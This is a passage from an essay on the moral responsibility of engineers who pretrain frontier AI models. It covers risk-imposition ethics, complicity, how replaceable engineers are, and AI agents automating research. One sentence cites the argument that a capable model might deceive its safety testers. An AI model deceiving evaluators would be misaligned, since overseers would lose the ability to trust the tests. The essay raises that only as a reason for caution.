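The other case, which Smith takes from McCarthy, is about a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he tips it into a pond, his neighbour has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he tips it into a river, each of a million people downstream has a one-in-a-million chance. A threshold between these two figures would favour the river. But if the million risks are independent, the chance that at least one person comes to harm is

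1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

As in the river example, many harms from the misuse of AI pose a tiny risk to each person but will almost certainly hurt someone. Extinction is different because everyone would die. If a model had a 1% chance of killing everyone, each person alive would face a 1% risk, ten times that of the neighbour with the pond. So any threshold strict enough to protect the neighbour would also rule out imposing that risk without a strong justification.

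McCarthy defends his broader right by distinguishing between infringing a right and acting wrongly overall. If I fall ill and only a drug from your large supply can save me in time, taking it infringes your property right but may still be permissible. He thinks imposing a risk can be permissible in the same way, if the reasons for it sufficiently outweigh the burden on the people exposed. Smith replies that this makes rights too easy to override if a wish for toast can outweigh them.

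Smith himself proposes that people have a right against risks whose bad outcome would be a normal result of the act, meaning one that needs no special explanation. The sleeper's death would need none, however many revolvers there were. If making toast kills the neighbour, something else must have gone wrong, such as faulty wiring or a gas leak. On this view, whether frontier training violates people's rights depends on how a disaster would be explained rather than on how probable it is. Someone who thinks that nobody knows how to control very capable models would see a disaster as a normal result of building them, while someone who thinks it would take several separate failures would see it as closer to the toast case.

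Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people who appeal to rights cannot oppose advanced AI without hypocrisy, because they drive to work, which raises other people's risk of death. This is a good objection to anyone who thinks every risk is forbidden, but McCarthy doesn't think that. Driving is also different from frontier AI, because most people both take and impose the small risks of driving, under rules they can vote to change, whereas a few companies are deciding how much risk everyone else will bear from frontier AI.

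Asking everyone's permission is impractical. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that "informed consent" in the medical sense requires that each individual can opt out. If everyone affected by a large engineering project could opt out, a single refusal would stop it. Häggström therefore calls for collective consent through democratic elections in which voters understand the risks and candidates debate them. He finds that none of these conditions currently holds. Engineers can't organise such an election, but they can know that none has been held.

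### Amodei's case for building

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how people build it, rather than being a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the model's safeguards. Whether a lab loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see what is happening inside it, and whether it will hold the model back if something looks wrong. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small.

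Amodei also thinks that much would be lost by abstaining. In his earlier essay, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that not building it would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. He also thinks a careful company can improve its rivals through what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says that rivals then become much more interested in those practices.

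If he is right, training at a careful lab need not be reckless, and wrong A does not apply there. But his argument also gives the engineers more responsibility, because the danger would then depend partly on how carefully they work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that good work and moderate caution will be enough for much more capable ones. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment is weaker than it sounds, because a driver with bad brakes can truthfully say that it is possible to drive safely. To answer the charge of recklessness, a lab must show that it is taking adequate precautions now.

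Amodei partly concedes this. He calls building AI too fast reckless, wants the whole industry to slow down, and has delayed one of Anthropic's training runs. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) would put the burden of proof on developers to show that the risks are manageable. Häggström agrees, and adds that present safety tests cannot show this, since no finite set of tests covers every situation and a capable model might deceive the testers.

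### Does believing in a large risk rule the work out?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there, accusing the labs of gambling with people's lives, as Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'*. Other staff publicly agreed that the danger was real but stayed in their jobs. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found their response shocking. Newport doubts that the AI agents now in use can become superintelligent, but he objects to people continuing to build something they believe might kill everyone. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist* states a similar conclusion in its title.

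This objection relies on what the builders believe, so it does not by itself show that frontier training is dangerous. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls extinction by AI a story the industry has imposed on everyone else. If he is right, an engineer who believes the story and carries on is like someone who pulls the trigger of a toy gun thinking it may be loaded. Their attitude is terrible, but they put nobody in danger. Wrong A, at least in its extinction form, requires a real risk that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

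Suppose that the risk is real. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that even a high chance of catastrophe may be worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without it. If it succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, people alive today gain on average when

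(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The result depends heavily on how many years of life success would add. If it added only 20, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The model also leaves out future generations, as Bostrom makes clear, and compares only building superintelligence now with never building it. When he adds the option of waiting while safety research advances, a high initial risk usually justifies a delay, though typically of less than ten years. For many settings of the model, he favours reaching the capability quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment. That would support the pretraining engineers' work and leave most of the caution to the people who decide on release.

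But patients choose surgery for themselves. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent, and asks for the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. He also doubts that many people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for a very long life. Bostrom's calculations may show that a gamble is good for people on average, but a surgeon who operates on an unwilling patient wrongs that patient even if the operation goes well.

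The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model, because the risks add up. If each release carried an independent 2% risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98^35, or slightly less than half, even though each team could honestly say that its own run was within the limit.

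### If others will build it anyway

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, shares the critics' view of the danger but took a job at a frontier lab, to help design Claude's character. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this risk on everyone, and that the medical and economic benefits don't justify it at present. He thinks that even if we care only about people now alive, it would probably be better if superintelligence came at least a few years later and safety research had time to improve. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else might build it instead.

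This reason has some force for a single lab. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk?* notes that if one lab abstains, another will probably build the same thing. Yet every lab can say this about the others. Häggström compares this reasoning to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by breaking an agreement but both do worse if neither keeps it. Carlsmith replies that restraint works only with people who might reciprocate, and some developers intend to continue whatever anyone else does.

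The history of the labs makes the argument look worse. According to Häggström, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and later xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group had a reason to think it would be the responsible one, and each added a competitor.

Amodei admits that leading the field also accelerates it. He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz uses both admissions to argue that if a lab can improve its rivals' conduct from second place, it doesn't need to push the frontier to do so. Amodei can then claim only that the race to the top works somewhat better from the front. He may be right, but stories about recruits are weak evidence for a benefit that has to outweigh the harm of a faster race. An engineer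 at a lab with no special record of caution cannot use the argument.

### No wrong, or a lesser evil?

Amodei and Carlsmith both defend working at Anthropic, but their arguments would give an engineer different defences. If Amodei is right that careful choices can make the risk very small, and Anthropic is making them, its engineers are not taking part in wrong A. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction. He argues that its work may still be better than the alternatives, which makes it at most a lesser evil.

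Lepora and Goodin insist that a lesser evil is still an evil. They write in *On complicity and compromise* that contributing to a wrong may be the right thing to do "if that is the only way to achieve ...". They prefer this description to saying that a helper with pure intentions has done nothing wrong. McCarthy's distinction gives the same result for risk, since a justified risk still infringes the rights of the people exposed to it. *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm?* notes that McCarthy also thinks we can owe people compensation for a risk that never harmed them.

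An engineer who accepts the lesser-evil defence therefore takes on obligations that an innocent person would not have. They should look for safer ways to achieve the same good and support efforts to make the gamble unnecessary. Carlsmith accepts something close to this. He thinks Anthropic should be ready to back a general halt to building superintelligence until people understand it far better, and that a time may come when it should drop out of the race even if no other lab does.

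The defence also has to cover more under wrong A than under wrong B, because a co-principal shares responsibility for the whole gamble and has to justify all of it, not just a helper's contribution. The justification can also stop holding while the engineer's own work stays the same. If a lab dropped its precautions or rejected a workable agreement to slow down, the engineers who kept its training runs going could no longer claim to be preventing something worse.

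## How much does frontier training depend on these engineers?

A lab needs a pretraining run and a cluster to make a new frontier model from scratch, but it can usually make one without any particular engineer. Both facts matter for blame, because Lepora and Goodin grade a contribution to a wrong partly by its centrality. Centrality is the share of the possible ways the wrong could happen, weighted by probability, in which the contribution is necessary. Pretraining as a whole can score 1, while most of the people who do it score close to 0.

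### A worked example

Suppose a lab has decided to train a new base model, and the work could go one of four ways. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| How the work goes | Probability | Does the lab need pretraining and a cluster? | A rare specialist? | An ordinary engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth run: colleagues can cover for anyone | 0.50 | Yes | No | No |
| Routine trouble: machines often fail, but new hires can cope | 0.25 | Yes | No | No |
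| Hard fault: the learning goes wrong in a way that only the specialist can trace | 0.15 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stretched team: the run fails if anyone leaves | 0.10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The probabilities add up to 1, so centrality is simply the total for the rows marked "yes":

- pretraining and a cluster: 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 1
- rare specialist: 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25
- ordinary engineer: 0.10

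If AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, learned to trace the hard fault, the lab would need the specialist only when the team was stretched. The specialist's centrality would fall from 0.25 to 0.10, the same as the ordinary engineer's. A second human expert would have a similar effect. If a colleague could trace the fault and was free to do so nine times out of ten, the specialist would be necessary in only a tenth of the hard-fault cases, and the specialist's centrality would be 0.015 + 0.10, or 0.115.

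Individuals' centrality scores don't add up to the score of the function they perform. If a team had enough spare people to survive any one departure, every member would score 0, yet the lab would have no model if they all left. This is the firing-squad problem again. Centrality can help one engineer judge what difference resigning would make, but it is little help in judging the responsibility of the whole team.

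The result also depends on the date. Few engineers' departures would stop a model for good, but many could delay it. If an engineer's departure would set a run back by three months, the lab needs that engineer to have the model by spring, but not to have it by the end of the year. Those three months matter to anyone who thinks safety research needs more time, so the description of the wrong has to include a date for the calculation to mean much.

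The scores fall further for a harm that someone later commits with a model. Suppose a fraudster would use this lab's model in half of the ways the fraud could happen, and a rival's model in the rest. If everything else stays the same, the centrality of the lab's pretraining drops from 1 to 0.5, the specialist's from 0.25 to 0.125, and the ordinary engineer's from 0.10 to 0.05.

If an engineer didn't do the job, someone else usually would. On Lepora and Goodin's theory, this makes the engineer's contribution smaller. On Kutz's theory, it makes no difference, because the engineer still takes part.

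### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

The example assumes that the lab wants a new base model, but it can often improve an old one. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and o4-mini, its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, on GPT-4o. Making o3 therefore required the work of the engineers who pretrained GPT-4o, but not the work of those preparing OpenAI's next pretraining run.

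Two chief scientists recently published figures that help show how much each stage adds. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI puts pretraining first, arguing that the other methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that pretraining loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss leaves out whatever the model gains from reinforcement learning.

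OpenAI's models show how large that gain can be. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026). The o3 model scored 149, again with roughly the same loss as GPT-4o, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the improvement to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137. So a better base model added 10 points to GPT-4o's score, while more work on a base of about the same quality added 22. The comparison is rough, since GPT-4.5 had its own post-training.

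These scores do not reduce the centrality of pretraining. OpenAI needed both a base model and reinforcement learning to make o3, so both stages score 1 on centrality. Centrality measures whether a contribution is necessary, not its share of the credit. Dividing the credit would require another measure, and the post-training teams behind o3 would score well on the index.

The balance of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning has also shifted. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, OpenAI increased the amount of pretraining about a millionfold, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). New abilities came mostly from this increase in scale. A model gets a correction for every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may produce thousands of tokens before it gets any feedback, and then only on whether the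 final answer was right. The same essay estimates that an hour of reinforcement learning can teach a model between a thousand and a million times less than an hour of pretraining.

Even so, reinforcement learning was cheap at first because labs had done so little of it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the drop in pretraining compute from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 partly to a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and that a run following the old trend would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed its chips to serve customers and run experiments. Reasoning models offered similar gains for a small fraction of what such a run would cost, although spending on post-training was growing fast and already becoming comparable.

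The bet on reasoning models succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, from April 2026, found that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. The best explanation was that reasoning models had jumped ahead once and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Pretraining progress has since sped up too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, analysed figures for 13 OpenAI models. Their log-perplexity, a form of pretraining loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February, about seven times as fast. OpenAI measured this on text from its own codebase, so the change might be smaller for other kinds of text. But Anthropic has seen something similar. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心,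 2026) reported that an internal model from November 2026 had a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Anthropic's best released model.

Bigger clusters explain only part of this. The same Chinese report quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who disclosed that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, and in many cases far fewer. A common rule of thumb makes it possible to compare this with Llama 3 405B. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, so Meta's run needed roughly

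6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

McCandlish's upper limit is only about 2.6 times that, for far more capable models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who likewise thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of each unit of compute.

If better methods account for most of the progress, the people who find them are harder to do without than the people who add more chips. The cluster still matters because researchers run experiments on it to find better methods. Both stages of training also use it, so the engineers who build it remain necessary whichever stage is producing the gains.

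Compute also moves easily between projects. In August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model, and the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Teams working on other models increased their use enough to offset about 85% of the fall, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). If one project stops, a cluster engineer's work therefore probably goes into whatever the lab chooses to train next.

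### How many people does it take?

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 credited 18 people as core contributors to pretraining. Most of them led one part of the work, such as throughput, uptime, hardware correctness or the dataset. The architecture and optimization leads each had a deputy. The full credits list well over 200 people, including those who worked on vision, reinforcement learning, evaluation and deployment.

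Newer contributor lists are longer. Meta credited more than 500 people for Llama 3, and listed those who worked on it for at least two-thirds of the project separately from those who worked on it for at least a fifth. Google credited more than 3,000 for Gemini 2.5 in 2025. Neither total is the size of the pretraining team, and a company loses nothing by crediting more people. The group of just over 40 that Nick Joseph managed at Anthropic in 2024 is probably a better guide to how many people do the core work.

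A list of credits also can't show how many of those people the lab could have done without. A conversation about GPT-4.5 that OpenAI published in April 2025 gives a better clue. Sam Altman, the chief executive, recalled that the project had taken hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort. He then asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of both models, guessed five to ten people.

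Paino's team already had better software, a larger cluster and a record of what had gone wrong before. Training a model of a given strength may thus require a specialist in 2023 but not two years later. This supports tying the wrong to a particular time. The most skilled engineers mainly affect how soon a capability arrives, and much of what they learn later makes it easier for less skilled people to reproduce that capability.

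### The team that scaled GPT-2 and GPT-3

The best historical case for the importance of a few individuals is the group at OpenAI that scaled up its early language models. Six people wrote the GPT-2 paper in 2019, and 31 wrote the GPT-3 paper in 2020. Between the two papers, the largest model grew from 1.5 billion weights to 175 billion.

The journalist Karen Hao describes how this came about in her book on OpenAI. Alec Radford had shown with GPT-1 that the basic idea worked. Dario Amodei, who then led several research teams at OpenAI, wanted a language model that could discuss human values well enough for people to train it through feedback. His teams had also found the scaling laws, which suggested that models would keep improving as they got larger. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs, and Amodei proposed using all of them at once to train a single model.

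Many colleagues thought this absurd. At the time, a run on a few dozen chips counted as large. Some researchers argued for growing the models gradually, which they considered more measured and scientific. Amodei prevailed with the support of Altman and two other leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever.

Hao thinks no other company would have done the same, at least not for some time. Google had invented the transformer, the design that GPT-3 used, but its head of research, Jeff Dean, could not persuade his colleagues to pool their computing power for one giant model. Researchers at Meta lobbied their managers for more resources without success. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China would have received a billion dollars for a technology with no clear use. In Hao's account, most of the money arrived only after ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022.

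The OpenAI group behind GPT-3 very likely made large language models arrive sooner, though whether by one year or by several is guesswork. Other labs were already building them but were a long way behind. Before GPT-3, Google had trained a language model with 11 billion weights, and Microsoft one with 17 billion. DeepMind followed with 280 billion in 2021, and Google with 540 billion in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT. GPT-3 had helped persuade DeepMind to go faster.

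The scale of GPT-3 was also a leadership decision. Amodei could propose it because he ran the teams, but he needed executives to agree and a partner with a supercomputer. An engineer who kept the supercomputer's 10,000 chips running had much less influence over whether the training run happened.

Departures from OpenAI around the start of 2021 tested how far the work depended on particular people. Amodei left to found Anthropic with a group of colleagues that included Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper. All four had worked on the original scaling laws paper. OpenAI had lost much of the leadership of its most important project, but it still trained GPT-4, finishing the pretraining in 2022. Pachocki, who had become known at OpenAI for a system that played the video game Dota 2, led that run overall.

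The people who left OpenAI were enough to start a second frontier lab, but OpenAI could do without them. They were easier to replace because Radford and Sutskever stayed and Anthropic's founders had already published much of what they knew. If the whole group had left in 2018, the result might have been different.

The departure affected the industry more than it affected OpenAI, which kept going and gained a rival. An engineer who changes labs may therefore speed up the field more than one who stays, even though both seem replaceable to their own companies. This matters when judging the ethics of their work.

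### Pay, hiring and moves between labs

The labs behave as if good people were scarce. The *AI Talent Report*, published in January 2025 by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, put labour at 29 to 49% of frontier labs' total costs. Advertisements for jobs in AI software grew by nearly 32% a year between 2015 and 2022, while relevant bachelor's degrees grew by about 8% a year and relevant doctorates by about 3%.

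These figures describe AI work in general, and pretraining specialists are a tiny part of it. They also overstate the shortage, because people move in from other fields. The economists counted only 205 American doctorates in artificial intelligence in 2022, but nearly 1,500 in computer science and thousands more in subjects such as mathematics. OpenAI has hired researchers straight from high school, and Pachocki moved from work on a video game to work on GPT-4.

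Data-centre staff are also scarce. In 2020, half of the data-centre managers in one survey had trouble finding skilled workers, and 71% were worried about it in 2023. But most of these jobs require a degree, a trade-school course or similar experience, so a company can train more people for them within a few years. In the meantime, a lab with plenty of money can attract staff from other employers.

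When a rich lab loses a scarce engineer, it can hire a replacement from a competitor, but the competitor then has the vacancy. If there are too few such engineers, some positions will stay unfilled, so a resignation may slow the field slightly even though the engineer's old team never notices. This happens only if the engineer leaves frontier work altogether rather than moving to another lab.

Pay at the top rose sharply in 2025. In June, Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers of about that size. Both men had reasons to shape the story, but neither disputed that a few researchers could command very large sums.

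Such pay is good evidence that an engineer makes a large contribution, but weak evidence that the lab couldn't train the model without them. Suppose a cluster costs $20 billion and runs at 40% of its theoretical speed, about what Meta achieved with Llama 3. An engineer who raises this to 41% gets 2.5% more training from the same machines, which is worth about $500 million. The lab could still have trained the model without that engineer, but it would have taken slightly longer or cost slightly more.

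Companies that tried to buy their way to the frontier have had mixed results. Anthropic began with people and little hardware, and is now one of the leading labs. xAI relied more heavily on hardware. Transformer reports that Grok 4, xAI's 2025 model, received more pretraining than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University thought xAI had tried to use brute force. "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy," he told Transformer. A year later, xAI was renting one of its largest clusters to Anthropic. xAI may have had good commercial reasons, but the deal suggests that Anthropic's researchers could make better use of those chips than xAI's could.

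Meta's hiring campaign is harder to interpret. In the same few months of 2025, it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, ordered huge numbers of chips, and paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Nobody outside Meta can say how much the new staff contributed to any improvement in its later models.

### How much of the work can AI do?

Until recently, only another person could replace an engineer, but OpenAI now measures how often its agents can. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) is the most detailed account of this by any lab, and its results vary widely by task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded in 79% of the checks on training runs that researchers gave them, but in only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code to serve models.

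Watching a training run used to be a recognised job, and the GPT-4 credits list a group for "training run babysitting". If agents handle four out of five checks, a lab now needs fewer people for this. The lower figure is for inference, which means running finished models for users, so it doesn't directly measure how well agents write training software. But both kinds of code have to split a model across many chips and keep those chips working at full speed, so agents may well struggle with both.

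Agents are improving quickly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reported that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks they completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for those that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. Researchers gave them different tasks in October than in March, so part of the rise may come from people learning what to delegate.

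By October, the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, or $600,000 a year over 250 working days. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that many respondents did not think their teammates were irreplaceable.

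AI agents already provide some of the help that infrastructure engineers used to give their colleagues. In its September report, OpenAI described several teams that held regular sessions to help researchers fix failed experiments. Attendance fell during 2026. One team stopped holding the sessions and used the time to improve the systems instead.

Agents still often need human help with long tasks. In the same report, OpenAI found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Planning made up very little of what agents wrote, and people continued to set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

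Until recently, new ideas were a human strength. In interviews with OpenAI, researchers credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' poor research judgment, but one had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

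Anthropic reports a similar change in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which tracks how much of the company's research and development its model, Claude, leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. According to The Rundown AI, the share Claude leads rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August 2026. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind this figure. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it and tested the repair, then asked an engineer whether to put it into use.

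Outside evidence points the same way but is thin. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought help from AI probably explained most of this speedup. AP (2026) reported the broader claim that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR ran no controlled experiment, and outsiders cannot check its reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

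Some researchers doubt that agents are ready for the less defined part of the work. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concludes that frontier agents still struggle with research that has no fixed goal. The team calls the finding tentative and plans to use a larger sample and newer models. Its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which is partly why they recruited collaborators with other views.

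The worked example gives a sense of what these success rates could mean for a specialist. Suppose agents could trace the hard fault as often as they now succeed at writing code to serve models, which is 25% of the time. The lab would still need the specialist in the other 75% of such cases, and the specialist's centrality would be

0.10 + (0.15 × 0.75) ≈ 0.21

If agents could trace it as reliably as they check training runs, the figure would be

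0.10 + (0.15 × 0.21) ≈ 0.13

A rare fault that no one else has been able to fix is probably harder than either task, so the true reduction may be smaller for now. It should grow as agents improve.

Automation could also make the people who remain more central. OpenAI expects that as agents take over more tasks, the tasks they can't do will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. A lab might also use agents as a reason to employ fewer people. In the example, suppose it cut the team so far that the chance of a stretched team rose from 0.10 to 0.30, and the chance of a smooth run fell from 0.50 to 0.30. Even if agents could trace every hard fault, the specialist and the ordinary engineer would then each have a centrality of 0.30, which is more than the specialist had before the lab used agents and three times what the ordinary engineer had.

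## Does having a rare skill bring a heavier duty?

Being hard to replace is not a fault, because it can change without any change in what a person could be ashamed or proud of. The specialist whose centrality was 0.25 would become less central as soon as the lab hired a second expert, although her work, knowledge and intentions would stay the same.

Scarcity raises blame by raising centrality. Suppose the wrong has a badness of 10, both engineers are fully responsible, and centrality accounts for their whole contribution. Under Reagle's equation, the specialist scores 1 × 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 and the ordinary engineer scores 1 × 10 × 0.10 = 1. The gap already includes everything that scarcity adds. A critic who then doubles the specialist's score because hardly anyone else could do her job is counting scarcity twice.

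Another claim is that people who have the power to stop or slow a harm have a duty to use it. This can also count the same duty twice. If the lab needs the specialist in a quarter of the ways the run could succeed, her absence would stop it in that same quarter, so a duty to walk out is the same as the duty not to contribute. Her power adds a further duty only if her skill lets her do more than withhold her labour. For example, she might warn people who would believe her, bargain for safer conditions, check whether the lab is keeping its promises, or move to work on security.

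### Young and Miller on ability

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young argues in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) that when no single person causes an injustice, such as sweatshop labour, everyone whose actions help to produce it shares a responsibility to change it. She offers four considerations for deciding how much each person should do: power, privilege, interest and collective ability.

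Young uses "power" to mean influence over the process that causes the harm. A pretraining specialist can affect when a model is ready and how good it is, but seldom decides whether the lab trains it. Executives have more of this power, so they bear more of the responsibility.

By the standard of privilege, people bear more responsibility if they benefit from the present arrangement and could change their conduct without hardship. A specialist who can earn millions of dollars therefore bears much more than the technician who replaces broken chips at the same site.

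Young thinks that people with an interest in ending an injustice, including its victims, have a particular responsibility to work against it. This is harder to apply to engineers because their interests conflict. Their shares may be worth more if the lab moves fast, but an AI catastrophe could kill them and their families along with everyone else.

The engineers have a lot of collective ability, which Young associates with groups that can already act together, such as unions, churches and shareholders. Pretraining teams are small, and their members understand one another's work and have former colleagues at rival labs. They could agree on a position far more easily than the millions of people who use the models.

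Young designed this account for harms like wrong C, the slow social damage to which many firms contribute. She held that people who do too little deserve criticism but not blame, because the responsibility concerns what they should do next. Martha Nussbaum objects in her foreword to the book that someone who ignores a responsibility today is at fault tomorrow for having ignored it. Nussbaum seems right, at least where the action was clear and easy. A rare skill can therefore lead to extra blame indirectly, when its owner had an effective way to reduce a harm and did not use it.

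David Miller, another political philosopher, examines a simpler rule in *Distributing Responsibilities* (2001). Under this rule, the capacity principle, whoever is best able to put a bad situation right should do it. For example, if a swimmer is in trouble, the strongest swimmer on the beach should go in.

Miller finds the principle incomplete. "Best able" doesn't distinguish how likely people are to succeed from how great a burden the attempt would be for them, and the strongest swimmer on the beach may also be the most frightened. The principle also ignores how the trouble started, so under it a strong passer-by would be responsible for the rescue ahead of the person who pushed the victim off the pier. Miller therefore treats capacity as one of several connections that can make someone responsible for a remedy, along with having caused the harm, being morally to blame for it, having benefited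 from it and belonging to the same community as the victim.

An engineer who helped train a dangerous model has a duty to reduce the danger that doesn't rest on talent alone, because the engineer also helped cause the danger and usually benefited from the work. An equally gifted physicist who has never worked on AI could perhaps learn to secure a lab's model weights, but has much less of a duty to do so.

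Neither Young nor Miller gives engineers with rare skills a special reason to leave. If Amodei is right that careful work can make the risks very small, the people best able to do that work may have a duty to stay. Greater ability strengthens whatever duty the facts support, but the facts about frontier training are in dispute.

### Cooperation with evil

For centuries, Catholic theologians have treated replaceability as morally important. Their doctrine of cooperation with evil owes much to Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century bishop who distinguished two ways of helping a wrongdoer. Formal cooperation, which means sharing the wrongdoer's bad intention, is always wrong. Material cooperation means helping without sharing that intention, and is permissible for a sufficiently serious reason.

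According to later handbooks, helping with a wrong requires a more serious reason if the wrong is worse, if the help is closer to it, or if the wrongdoer would struggle to find the same help elsewhere. A shop assistant who sells something that every other shop stocks may need only the ordinary reason of keeping a job, but the only locksmith in town who can open a certain safe needs a much better one.

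Fear of losing a job does not always excuse helping with a wrong. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the view that a servant who fears dismissal commits no mortal sin by repeatedly carrying the ladder his master uses to climb through a window and violate a young woman. The wrong is too serious for the servant's wages to outweigh it, even though someone else could carry the ladder.

At a frontier lab, the doctrine lets an ordinary engineer who helps with an uncertain and distant harm rely on fairly modest reasons, such as a salary and useful work. A specialist would need a better reason, perhaps solid evidence that her lab reduces the overall danger. Lepora and Goodin reach much the same answer by a different method. They count dependence as part of the size of the contribution, which a justification must then outweigh, whereas the theologians use it to decide how strong the justification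 must be. Combining the two methods would again count scarcity twice.

The concession to replaceable people applies to those who help with a wrongful act. Theologians are much stricter about immediate cooperation, which means taking part in the act itself, and many rule it out for any grave wrong. If training a particular model is reckless, the engineers who run the training job are taking part in that act, so being replaceable does little to excuse them.

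### Does this penalise talent?

Suppose two engineers do similar work and know the same things about the risks, but one has spent ten years becoming extremely good at it. It seems unfair to tell her that she needs a stronger justification for doing the job, or owes the world more effort, because she studied harder. The rule could also have bad effects, because an engineer could lower her obligations by staying mediocre, or by teaching a colleague everything she knows so that neither is hard to replace.

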